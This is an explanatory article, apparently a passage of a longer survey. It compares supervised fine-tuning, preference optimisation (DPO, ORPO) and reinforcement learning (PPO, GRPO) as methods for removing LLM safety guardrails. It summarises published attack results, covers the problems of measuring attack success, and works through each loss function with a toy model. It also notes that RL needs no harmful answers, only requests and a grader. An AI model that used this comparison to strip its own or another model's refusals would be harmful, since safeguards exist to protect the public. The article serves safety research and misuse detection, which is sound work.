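# Comparing supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning as tools for removing LLM safety guardrails

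## What are safety guardrails, and how is their removal measured?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Companies train chat models in two phases. During pre-training, the network learns to continue a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and becomes able to write about nearly any subject, including harmful ones. During post-training, the developer turns the network into an assistant that follows instructions but declines some of them. Safety guardrails are the model's trained tendency to refuse or deflect harmful requests. They are stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Filters that a company runs around the model to screen inputs and outputs are separate.

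Guardrail removal, which many papers call misalignment, is further training that makes a safety-trained model comply with requests it used to refuse. It uses ordinary post-training methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate given answers token by token. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers, so that the chosen one becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and an algorithm updates it according to the scores they receive. Researchers disagree about which method removes guardrails most effectively, and much of the disagreement comes from how they measure removal.

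### How refusals get into a model

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a fully open model family, describes a typical training sequence: several stages of pre-training, then SFT, then preference tuning, then RL. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 recipe without its RL stage, reports using a total of 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs for post-training. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets in that mix, contributes 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs.

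Developers can teach a model to refuse at any of these stages. The simplest way is to include harmful requests with polite refusals among the SFT examples. With preference pairs, developers match a refusal with a compliant answer and mark the refusal as better. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 100,000 preference pairs, used partly to teach the model which categories of request to refuse. The model's developers used refusals written by the model itself because human-written ones inflated the refusal rate and made the model forget other things.

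The older route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), made well known. People write demonstrations and then compare the model's outputs. A reward model learns from these comparisons to predict what people prefer, and its predictions supply the reward for RL. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, in practice, developers rarely run this pipeline only once. They keep revising the preference data, the safety policies and the reward model.

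Some guardrails limit what a model says without making it refuse. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how GPT-5's training moved from refusals to penalising unsafe outputs in proportion to their severity and rewarding help that stays within safety limits. A model trained this way may give a partial answer or point the user elsewhere, so counting refusals will not measure its safety accurately.

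Safety training teaches a model to withhold what it knows about harmful subjects rather than deleting that knowledge, as Gong, Ran and colleagues point out in *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models*. This restraint may also be shallow. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with their counterparts without safety training, using KL divergence, a measure of how much one model's output distribution differs from another's. Most of the difference was in the first few tokens of an answer, where a refusal begins, and the outputs were much more alike after that.

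### What researchers found in 2023

In October 2023 two groups showed how little it took to undo all this. Both used SFT.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had released, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, on 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 graded the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the paper reports the share that got a 5. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and raised that share from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama-2, it rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.3% with fifty. Harmless data also raised the share, but by less. One pass over Alpaca, a common set of everyday instructions, took GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama-2 from 0.3% to 16.1%.

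The other group, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), retrained eight open models from five organisations in *Shadow Alignment*, using 100 examples for each. They tested the models on 200 questions from three categories of harm that they had kept out of the training data. The original models answered between 0% and 25.5% of the questions, and the retrained models answered between 98.0% and 99.5%. Although the training was in English, the retrained Llama-2-13B also answered 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French. The models stayed useful, with no model's average across six tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and reading falling by more than one point. Meta had used about 100,000 safety examples on Llama-2, roughly a thousand times as many as the attack needed.

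That asymmetry would be expected if refusal is a shallow habit that leaves the model's other abilities intact, though the two studies did not establish the mechanism. The weakness persists. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of attack, most of them fine-tuning, on 21 open-weight models, including five with special defences. For every model, at least one attack succeeded with little loss of general ability.

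### Open weights and hosted fine-tuning

The 2023 experiments took place in two quite different settings. One used open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Whoever retrains such a model chooses the training method, the data, the settings, and whether to run any safety check afterwards. The developer can act only before release. Gong and colleagues conclude that developers can still filter the pre-training text or harden the model in advance, but that nobody can block a bad dataset or repair the retrained model on a stranger's machine.

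With a hosted service, the provider keeps the weights. The customer uploads data, the provider trains a private copy, and the customer uses that copy through an interface. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service, the only training setting they could change was the number of passes over the data. OpenAI's interface later came to accept supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (RL) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs. For RL, according to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide, the customer supplies prompts and a grader, and the platform samples several answers per prompt, scores them and updates the weights. The provider controls the procedure throughout and can screen the data, test the tuned model, realign it (train the refusals back in) or withdraw it.

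This second setting is shrinking, at least at OpenAI. Its *Deprecations* page records that organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026, and that active customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. The page also listed 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo, including fine-tuned versions, so the most famous hosted result of 2023 can no longer be reproduced on the original model. Open-weight models matter more for the question of which training method removes guardrails best, because attackers can use any method on them.

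### Jailbreaks and abliteration

A jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful answer out of a model without changing its weights. The output can look similar to that of a model whose guardrails have been removed. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, put harmful fine-tuning and jailbreaks in one broad class of attack but distinguish them because fine-tuning corrupts the training data and a jailbreak corrupts the prompt. In practice, a jailbreaker has to craft each request, whereas a model without guardrails answers a plainly worded one every time, for anyone who has a copy.

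Abliteration changes the model by identifying a direction in its internal activations associated with refusal, then removing that direction from the activations or the weights. It uses no training objective, so it does not belong in a ranking of objectives, but it is a useful comparison.

### The yardsticks

To measure removal, researchers give the model a list of harmful requests before and after training. The lists vary widely. Gong and colleagues ran most of their tests on 50 questions from the StrongREJECT benchmark, while Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, pooled 1,900 from four benchmarks. A judge then marks each answer. The judge may be a person, a search for refusal phrases, a classifier trained for the job, or another LLM with a rubric.

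Two summary numbers come out of this. Let *n* be the number of requests and *s*ᵢ the grade of the answer to request *i*. The mean harmfulness score is the plain average:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

The attack success rate is the share of answers at or above some cutoff *t*:

$$\text{ASR}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge t]$$

The bracketed term equals 1 when the grade reaches the cutoff and 0 otherwise. Studies set *t* differently, and it matters more than one might think. Take two invented models, each with 100 answers graded from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully harmful):

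| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | Mean | ASR, only 5 counts | ASR, 3 or more counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 4.20 | 80% | 80% |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 8 | 62 | 30 | 4.22 | 30% | 100% |

Model A still refuses one request in five and complies fully with the rest, while Model B never refuses but rarely complies fully. Their mean scores are equal. A looks far worse than B if only the top grade counts, but B looks worse if a 3 is enough. Which model is more dangerous depends on how useful a response graded 4 is to someone with bad intentions, which can't be determined by choosing a cutoff.

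With real answers, too, the measured success rate depends on the judge and the cutoff. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight judges from the literature to the same outputs. One judge's grades on a 1–5 scale gave a success rate of 4.6% with the cutoff at 3 and 1.3% when only a 5 counted. Two judges also disagreed about which model was weaker against a jailbreak. A classifier gave success rates of 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. A human annotator found hardly any difference (4.2% and 5.0%).

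Some of this is error. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audited judges against 6,442 human-verified samples and found that their mistakes inflate success rates, so an attack that looks stronger may only be better at triggering false positives. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) reports that LLM judges also tend to overrate answers that promise harmful content without providing it. An answer that announces a step-by-step guide and then stops can score as harmful. One remedy is to use several judges. Zhang and colleagues took a majority vote of three and report 0.84 agreement with human labels on a sample.

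These numbers are still informative when the differences are large. When Wan and colleagues tested abliterated models, all eight judges scored abliteration 58 to 91 points above the jailbreak. A jump from 2% to 90% will show up whichever judge is used, but a five-point gap between two training methods may well not, and many of the disputed rankings depend on gaps of about that size.

Comparing across papers is riskier still. Yang and colleagues reported 98.5% for Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on their 100 examples. Gong and colleagues trained the same model on the same examples, also updating all the weights, and got about 61%. The training settings, test questions and judge all differed, so nobody can tell from the two figures alone what caused the 37-point gap. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule that was written for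 jailbreaks but also applies here. Two success rates are comparable if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and if each is a valid measurement of its own quantity. The paper's analogy for a comparison that fails is a drug trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

Researchers measure utility as well as harmfulness, because training can wreck a model, and a wrecked model that agrees to everything is not much of a threat. Utility tests check ordinary abilities such as mathematics, knowledge and instruction following. Hossain and colleagues count an attack only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, drops by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, the attack that maximised harmfulness on Qwen3-8B cut its accuracy from 59% to 18%. Within the limit, all 21 models still reached at least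 0.74 on StrongREJECT, which scores responses from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer is.

### Objective, data and parameters

Anyone who retrains a model makes three separate choices: the objective, the data and which parameters to update. The objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers. In SFT it is likeness to a given answer, in preference optimisation it is the margin between two answers, and in RL it is a score. The data are the prompts and answers to which the objective is applied. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, while parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA and IA3 freeze the original weights and train a small added set.

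Each choice can shift the result by itself. When Gong and colleagues used SFT to update all of Llama-2's weights, one set of 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate by 59 points and another set of 100 raised it by 85. With SFT on the first set, LoRA raised the rate by 73 points and IA3 by 11. Someone who tried only IA3 on that set might have concluded that SFT hardly works.

Many disputes about rankings start when a comparison mixes differences in training objective with differences in which parameters are trained. Zhang and colleagues compare six methods: LoRA, QLoRA, AdaLoRA, IA3, DPO and ORPO. The first four share one objective, SFT, and differ in which parameters they train. DPO and ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) use different objectives and also receive extra data, since each prompt comes with a rejected answer as well as a chosen one. Ranking the six is a fair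 way to compare off-the-shelf tools, but a poor way to determine whether preference optimisation beats SFT.

RL makes it even harder to separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the data. SFT usually learns from answers from another source (off-policy data), whereas an RL run learns from answers the current model has just written (on-policy data), so changing the objective also changes the data. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), a study of how different objectives build refusals into a model, matched the training settings across SFT and ORPO but left out methods that generate their own data, because the loop of generating and scoring would have confounded the comparison. An experimenter can still hold fixed the prompts, the starting model and the choice of which parameters to train.

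## How does each training method act on a refusal?

Each training method has its own objective, called a loss if training minimises it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, expresses SFT, DPO, PPO and GRPO in a common form, in which training makes a text's tokens more or less likely by an amount the paper calls the gradient coefficient. The methods differ in where the text comes from and how the coefficient is set. In SFT the coefficient is always 1, while in GRPO it can be positive, negative or zero.

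A small invented case makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a safety-trained model has only three possible responses to some harmful request. It refuses with probability 0.90, gives a vague reply that neither refuses nor helps with probability 0.09, and complies with probability 0.01. Behind the three probabilities stand three raw scores, called logits, and a function called softmax converts one into the other:

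$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of response $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. Adding 1 to a logit multiplies that response's weight by *e*, about 2.72, and the division makes the three probabilities sum to 1 again. Any probability that refusal loses therefore goes to the other responses, and the methods differ considerably in how they distribute it.

This is a simplification, because a real model chooses token by token. The probability of a whole answer is a product:

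$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $|y|$ its length in tokens, $y_t$ its *t*-th token and $y_{<t}$ everything before that token. $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities they produce. If every token in a hundred-token answer had a 90% chance, the whole answer would have a probability of only about 0.00003, so "comply" in the toy case stands for a very large number of possible texts. Real answers also share weights, so a change meant for one affects others, whereas the toy model has three separate parameters. The toy model is a better guide to the direction of a change than to its size.

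### SFT raises one answer and lets the rest fall

The SFT loss is the negative log probability of the answer supplied:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

In guardrail removal, $y$ is an answer that complies. The toy model complies with probability 0.01, so the loss starts at 4.61 (using natural logarithms, as throughout). The loss would be 0.11 at a probability of 0.90, and it reaches zero only at a probability of 1.

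Each update raises the compliance logit in proportion to the gap between compliance's probability and 1 (0.99 at the start), and lowers the logits for refusal and the vague reply in proportion to their current probabilities (initially 0.90 and 0.09). Refusal does not appear in the formula, but it takes nearly all the downward push because it holds nearly all the probability. After one step of size 1, the probabilities are 0.77 for refusal, 0.17 for the vague reply and 0.06 for compliance. The vague reply becomes more likely at first because its logit falls much less than refusal's. This gain is temporary, because the loss can keep falling only if the probability of compliance keeps rising, which eventually leaves little for either alternative.

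Real text is messier than the toy example. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) point out in *ORPO* that the SFT loss does not directly penalise unwanted answers. When they trained OPT-350M, a small language model, on only the preferred answers from a public set of dialogue comparisons, the log probabilities of the rejected answers rose too. Two replies in the same conversational style have a lot in common, so training on one also makes the other more likely. A refusal and a compliant answer have much less in common, especially in their opening words, so training on compliant answers probably does make refusal less likely, as in the toy example. This is still a side effect, because the loss does not measure refusal.

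### DPO rewards a gap

Preference optimisation brings the refusal into the formula. DPO gets there by a piece of algebra that starts from the goal of RLHF, which is to earn a high score without drifting far from the starting model:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$\mathbb{E}$ means an average, taken over prompts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and answers the model writes to them, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of an answer. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own answers, and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the price of drift. This problem has an exact solution:

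$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model takes the reference's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows with the score, and rescales. The rescaling constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it very expensive to estimate. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round it. They rearranged the solution to express the score in terms of the model, $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$, and put that into the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Both answers have the same $Z$, so it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

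$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]\big),\qquad \Delta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\Delta(y)$ is how far an answer's log probability has risen above its value under the reference model, and $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The average is now over a fixed set of pairs. In guardrail removal, the chosen answer complies and the rejected one refuses. To add or restore refusals, a developer swaps the two answers and uses the same formula.

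In the toy case the model and its reference are identical at first, so the bracket starts at zero and the loss at 0.69, however firmly the model refuses. Each update then raises the compliance logit and lowers the refusal logit by the same amount, leaving the vague reply's logit unchanged. If these changes total +2 and −2, compliance's weight is multiplied by 7.39 and refusal's by 0.135. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.43 for refusal, 0.32 for the vague reply and 0.26 for compliance (they sum to more than 1 because of rounding).

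The probability of refusal has fallen by 0.47, and the vague reply has gained nearly half of that, although the training pair contained no information about it. A softmax multiplies the probability of every response whose logit doesn't change by the same factor, here 3.5, so the most likely of those responses gains the most probability.

By this point training has also nearly stopped. With $\beta$ set to 1 for simplicity, the loss is down to 0.02. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO weights each pair by how wrongly the model ranks it relative to the reference. Here that weight has dropped from 0.50 to 0.02. The toy model still refuses more often than it complies, but it complies so much more readily than its frozen copy that the pair now has little effect on training. The weighting is deliberate, because a version without it could make models degenerate.

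### Where the freed probability goes

The DPO loss depends on the probabilities of compliance and refusal only through their ratio. A model that gave the vague reply 90% of the time, refused 6% of the time and complied 4% of the time would have the same DPO loss as the model above.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of this. A reference model gives two answers with probability 0.5 each and never gives a third. The training data contain a single pair, in which the first answer is preferred to the second. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the second answer has probability zero, whatever happens to the others. A model that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore minimises the loss, even though the third answer wasn't in the training pair. PPO with a KL penalty can't reach this solution,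 because its optimum multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so the third answer's probability stays at zero.

The example shows only what the loss permits, not what training will do. A softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, and an ordinary run starts at the reference model, with nothing in particular to push it that far away. But Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on a synthetic problem with eight prompts and eight possible responses, and DPO raised the probability of a response missing from its data, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. They also proved that every solution PPO can reach minimises the DPO loss, but that some solutions that minimise the DPO loss cannot be reached by PPO.

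In the toy model, which has three separate dials, DPO always raises the probability of the chosen answer. In a real language model, where answers share weights, that probability can fall too, provided the rejected answer's falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and they produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to as low as 0.39, averaged over ten runs, and words including "No" and "Never" became more likely. In a more practical test, they used preference training to try to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe prompts more reliably, but its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

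A preference-training objective designed to strengthen a guardrail removed more than half of it. This gives risk assessors a reason to measure a model's behaviour after preference training rather than infer it from what the preference pairs were meant to teach.

Researchers are still debating why this happens. Xu and colleagues attribute it to narrow data, because the pairs cover few of the possible answers and the probabilities of the others can drift. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) argues that this can't be the full explanation, since DPO can reverse preferences and lower the average reward even when the data cover everything evenly. Razin and colleagues argue that the chosen answer's likelihood tends to fall more when the two answers are closer in the model's internal representation. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues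 (2026) trace the problem to the cancelled $Z$. They describe a model that gives three answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and trains on a pair made of the first two. If the likelihoods of both fall, the unseen third answer becomes more likely without any evidence in its favour. They also measured Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct token by token and found that most tokens' log probabilities moved by less than 2.5 under DPO, while the token that fell most in an answer typically lost around 10, so a few tokens accounted for much of the fall.

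These accounts are compatible and share a premise. As *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) states directly, DPO optimises the margin between two answers but doesn't constrain how probability spreads over the others. If similarity is the main driver, displacement should affect guardrail removal less than most uses of DPO, because a refusal and a compliant answer are about as different as two answers to one prompt can be. But probability can leak to vague replies even when the two answers are dissimilar, because that leak follows from the softmax.

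### ORPO adds the imitation that DPO lacks

ORPO keeps the pair, drops the reference model and adds the SFT loss. Hong and colleagues begin with a length-averaged probability $P_\theta$ and turn it into odds:

$$\log P_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}),\qquad \text{odds}_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)}{1-P_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

The averaging stops long answers from looking hopeless. A hundred tokens at 0.9 each give a $P_\theta$ of 0.9 and odds of 9, where the plain product would be close to zero. The full loss is

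$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}\right],\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the preference term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}$. The SFT part applies to the chosen answer only.

Zhang and colleagues, in their comparison of six methods, print ORPO's preference term without the inner logarithm, as $-\log\sigma$ of the odds ratio itself. *RainbowPO* (2024), a survey-like framework for preference methods, includes the logarithm, as the original paper does. In the toy case the odds are 0.0101 for compliance and 9 for refusal, a ratio of 1 to 891. With the logarithm, the preference term starts at 6.79. Without it, the term would start at 0.69 and its gradient with respect to the log odds would be about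 1,800 times smaller, so ORPO would behave almost like plain SFT at first. Zhang and colleagues trained with existing software libraries at their default settings, so the error is probably confined to the printed formula, but anyone who copied that formula would be running a different method.

The preference term pushes harder on refusal than on compliance. Its gradient multiplies each answer's push by $1/(1-P_\theta)$, which in the toy case is 1.01 for compliance and 10 for refusal. (A sentence in the ORPO paper describes this factor as larger when the probability is low, but the formula has it the other way round.) Worked through for all three logits, the term also raises the vague reply, because anything that takes probability away from refusal lowers refusal's odds. On its own, then, ORPO's preference term would leak at least as badly as DPO does. The imitation term is what closes off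 that route, as the losses for three states of the toy model show:

| State of the toy model | Refuse | Vague | Comply | SFT loss | DPO loss (β = 1) | ORPO preference term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.69 | 6.79 |
| After the DPO moves of +2 and −2 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 1.35 | 0.02 | 1.14 |
| Same ratio, mostly vague | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 3.28 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

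DPO doesn't distinguish between the last two rows, and ORPO's preference term slightly favours the vague model. The SFT loss, which ORPO includes, separates them clearly.

Zhang and colleagues argue that DPO lowers the probability of refusal but gives no token-level guidance towards any particular answer, whereas ORPO does lower it and also gives that guidance. Their measurements inside one trained model are consistent with this explanation. So is the theoretical result of Razin and colleagues that adding an SFT term counteracts likelihood displacement. In their safety experiments, however, removing pairs whose two answers were too similar worked better than adding the term, so the term reduces displacement but is not guaranteed to eliminate it.

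### PPO with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning replaces the supplied answer with a grader's score for whatever the model writes. PPO pursues the RLHF goal given above, score minus drift, through a substitute objective that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed for simulated robots and video games. Applied to text, it reads

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{PPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\min\!\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\right],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}$$

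and training pushes it up. $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the model that wrote the current batch of answers, so $\rho_t$ measures how far the probability of a token has moved since then. $A_t$ is the advantage, meaning how much better things turned out than expected. The expectation comes from a value model, a second network that PPO trains alongside the first to predict the score. The clip function holds $\rho_t$ within $\varepsilon$ of 1.

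The KL penalty enters through the reward at each token:

$$r_t=r_\phi(x,\,y_{\le t})-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}$$

$r_\phi$ is the reward model, which usually gives its score only at the last token.

PPO as used in RLHF therefore limits change in two ways, which people often confuse. Clipping limits change within a single round of updates. With Schulman and colleagues' example value of 0.2, if a complying answer had a probability of 0.01 when the model wrote it, the objective gives no further credit for raising that probability above 0.012 in that round. If the probability falls instead, the full loss still counts. In their tests on seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random controller scores 0 and the best result 1, the method averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit. The KL penalty limits the model's total distance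 from the frozen reference. In guardrail removal that reference is the safety-trained model, so the penalty pulls the model back towards refusing throughout training.

If the grader scores compliance 1 and the other two responses 0, the toy model's average score is its probability of complying, 0.01. Differentiating this score shows that the average update, leaving the brakes aside, points in the same direction as the SFT update but is only 0.01 times as large. This is because the model complies once in a hundred tries, and only those tries receive a positive score. The factor grows as compliance becomes more common, so RL on a firm refusal starts slowly and then speeds up. SFT has no such delay because it trains on an answer that someone else has already written and that the model would rarely have produced itself.

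The probability is also distributed differently. Refusing and being vague get the same score, so the exact solution multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, preserving their original ratio of ten to one. If compliance reaches 0.26, as it did under DPO, refusal has a probability of 0.67 and the vague reply 0.07. The KL divergence from the starting model is 0.63, against 0.92 for the DPO result, so the model reaches the same level of compliance with less change elsewhere. A grader that gave some credit for vagueness would change these numbers.

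The measurement problems described earlier affect this comparison. In this example, DPO appears to have done far more damage if we count refusals (0.43 left, against 0.67), but the same amount if we count harmful answers.

### GRPO learns from disagreement within a group

GRPO does away with the value model. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ answers, $y_1$ to $y_G$, and uses the group's own average as the expectation:

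$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\text{mean}(C_1,\dots,C_G)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$$C_i=\underset{t}{\text{mean}}\;\min\!\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat{A}_i\big)$$

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$C_i$ is PPO's clipped term, averaged over the tokens of answer *i*. $r_i$ is the score of that answer, std is the standard deviation, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is PPO's ratio for token *t* of answer *i*. In the standard form, which scores whole answers, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. The KL penalty moves from the reward to the objective. *DeepSeekMath* gives saving memory as the main reason for the design, since PPO's value model is typically about as large as the model it helps to train.

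If a group of eight responses contains seven refusals scored 0 and one compliant answer scored 1, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The compliant answer therefore gets an advantage of 2.65 and each refusal gets −0.38, so training makes the compliant answer more likely and the refusals less likely. Because each score's difference from the mean is divided by the standard deviation, a score matters only relative to the others in the group. A vague reply scored 0.1 in place of the compliant answer would also have an advantage of 2.65.

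If all eight scores are equal, every numerator is zero, and so is every advantage. The group contributes nothing to the score-driven part of the update. How often that happens depends on how firmly the model refuses. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, give the probability that a group is mixed as

$$P_{\text{mix}}=1-p^{G}-(1-p)^{G}$$

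where $p$ is the chance that any one answer falls on a given side of the line and the answers are independent draws. The toy model gives something other than a refusal 10% of the time, so a group of eight contains at least one such answer with probability 0.57. If the grader treats vague replies like refusals, only compliance counts, and the figure falls to 0.08. With refusal at 0.999 the chance of any non-refusal in the group is under 0.01, and more than 99 groups in 100 teach the model nothing.

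Chen and colleagues encountered this problem when they used GRPO to make Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models safer. They scored each answer as safe or unsafe, and found that in half of the eight-answer groups, every answer was unsafe. Those groups gave no push towards safety, since only the KL penalty and a term that rewards variety remained, and neither distinguishes safe answers from unsafe ones. The unsafe answers persisted and became more diverse.

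A model that refuses a request almost every time gives GRPO almost nothing to amplify, which helps the defender. PPO does only slightly better, because its value model soon learns to predict the zero score that every refusal gets, and the advantages shrink to nothing as well. *TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this as a defence by making a model's answers to harmful requests less varied. However, the protection applies to each request separately. A real model receives thousands of different prompts and refuses some much less reliably than others, and what it learns from those can carry over to the others.

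### What each method must be given

The formulas also determine what a person has to bring to the training run. Parameter-efficient variants such as LoRA make no difference here.

| Method | What the person supplies | Who writes the answers | Extra models during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Requests with compliant answers | Someone else | None |
| DPO | Requests, each with a compliant answer and a refusal | Usually someone else | Frozen reference |
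| ORPO | The same pairs as DPO | Usually someone else | None |
| PPO | Requests and a reward model | The model in training | Frozen reference, value model |
| GRPO | Requests and a grader | The model in training | Frozen reference |

The last column follows the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which counts three sets of weights for PPO (the model, the reference and the value function) and two for GRPO. If the grader is a reward model, it adds another set.

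SFT, DPO and ORPO all need harmful answers to train on, but Feng and colleagues stress that RL does not. Their harmful RL runs used the same requests as their harmful SFT runs, with a reward model instead of answers. They call this a major practical advantage for an attacker.

The training method affects where a company that offers fine-tuning as a service can find evidence of misuse. SFT examples and preference pairs contain the harmful text itself, so a filter can find it before training starts, even though half of each preference pair is a harmless refusal. An RL job arrives with only requests and a grader. Both can reveal what the customer is doing, since the requests have to be harmful for the training to work and the grader has to reward the model for answering them. The model writes the harmful answers later, on the provider's own machines, so a provider that screens only uploads will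 miss them. If the provider also reads a sample of what the model writes during training and watches which answers score well, it has evidence that no SFT upload could offer.

Open-weight models can be trained without uploading data to a provider that could screen it, so the availability of training data matters instead. Keeping collections of harmful answers out of circulation would hinder SFT and preference optimisation but do little against RL. However, RL can only amplify what the model is already able to write. In *DeepSeekMath*'s experiments on mathematics, RL made the model's most common answer right more often but did not raise the chance that at least one of many attempts was right. *DeepSeekMath* interprets this as RL making good answers more likely without adding fundamental ability. If the same holds for harmful requests, removing dangerous knowledge before release limits what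 RL can bring out, whereas the answers used in SFT can reintroduce that knowledge.

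## Which works better, supervised fine-tuning or preference optimisation?

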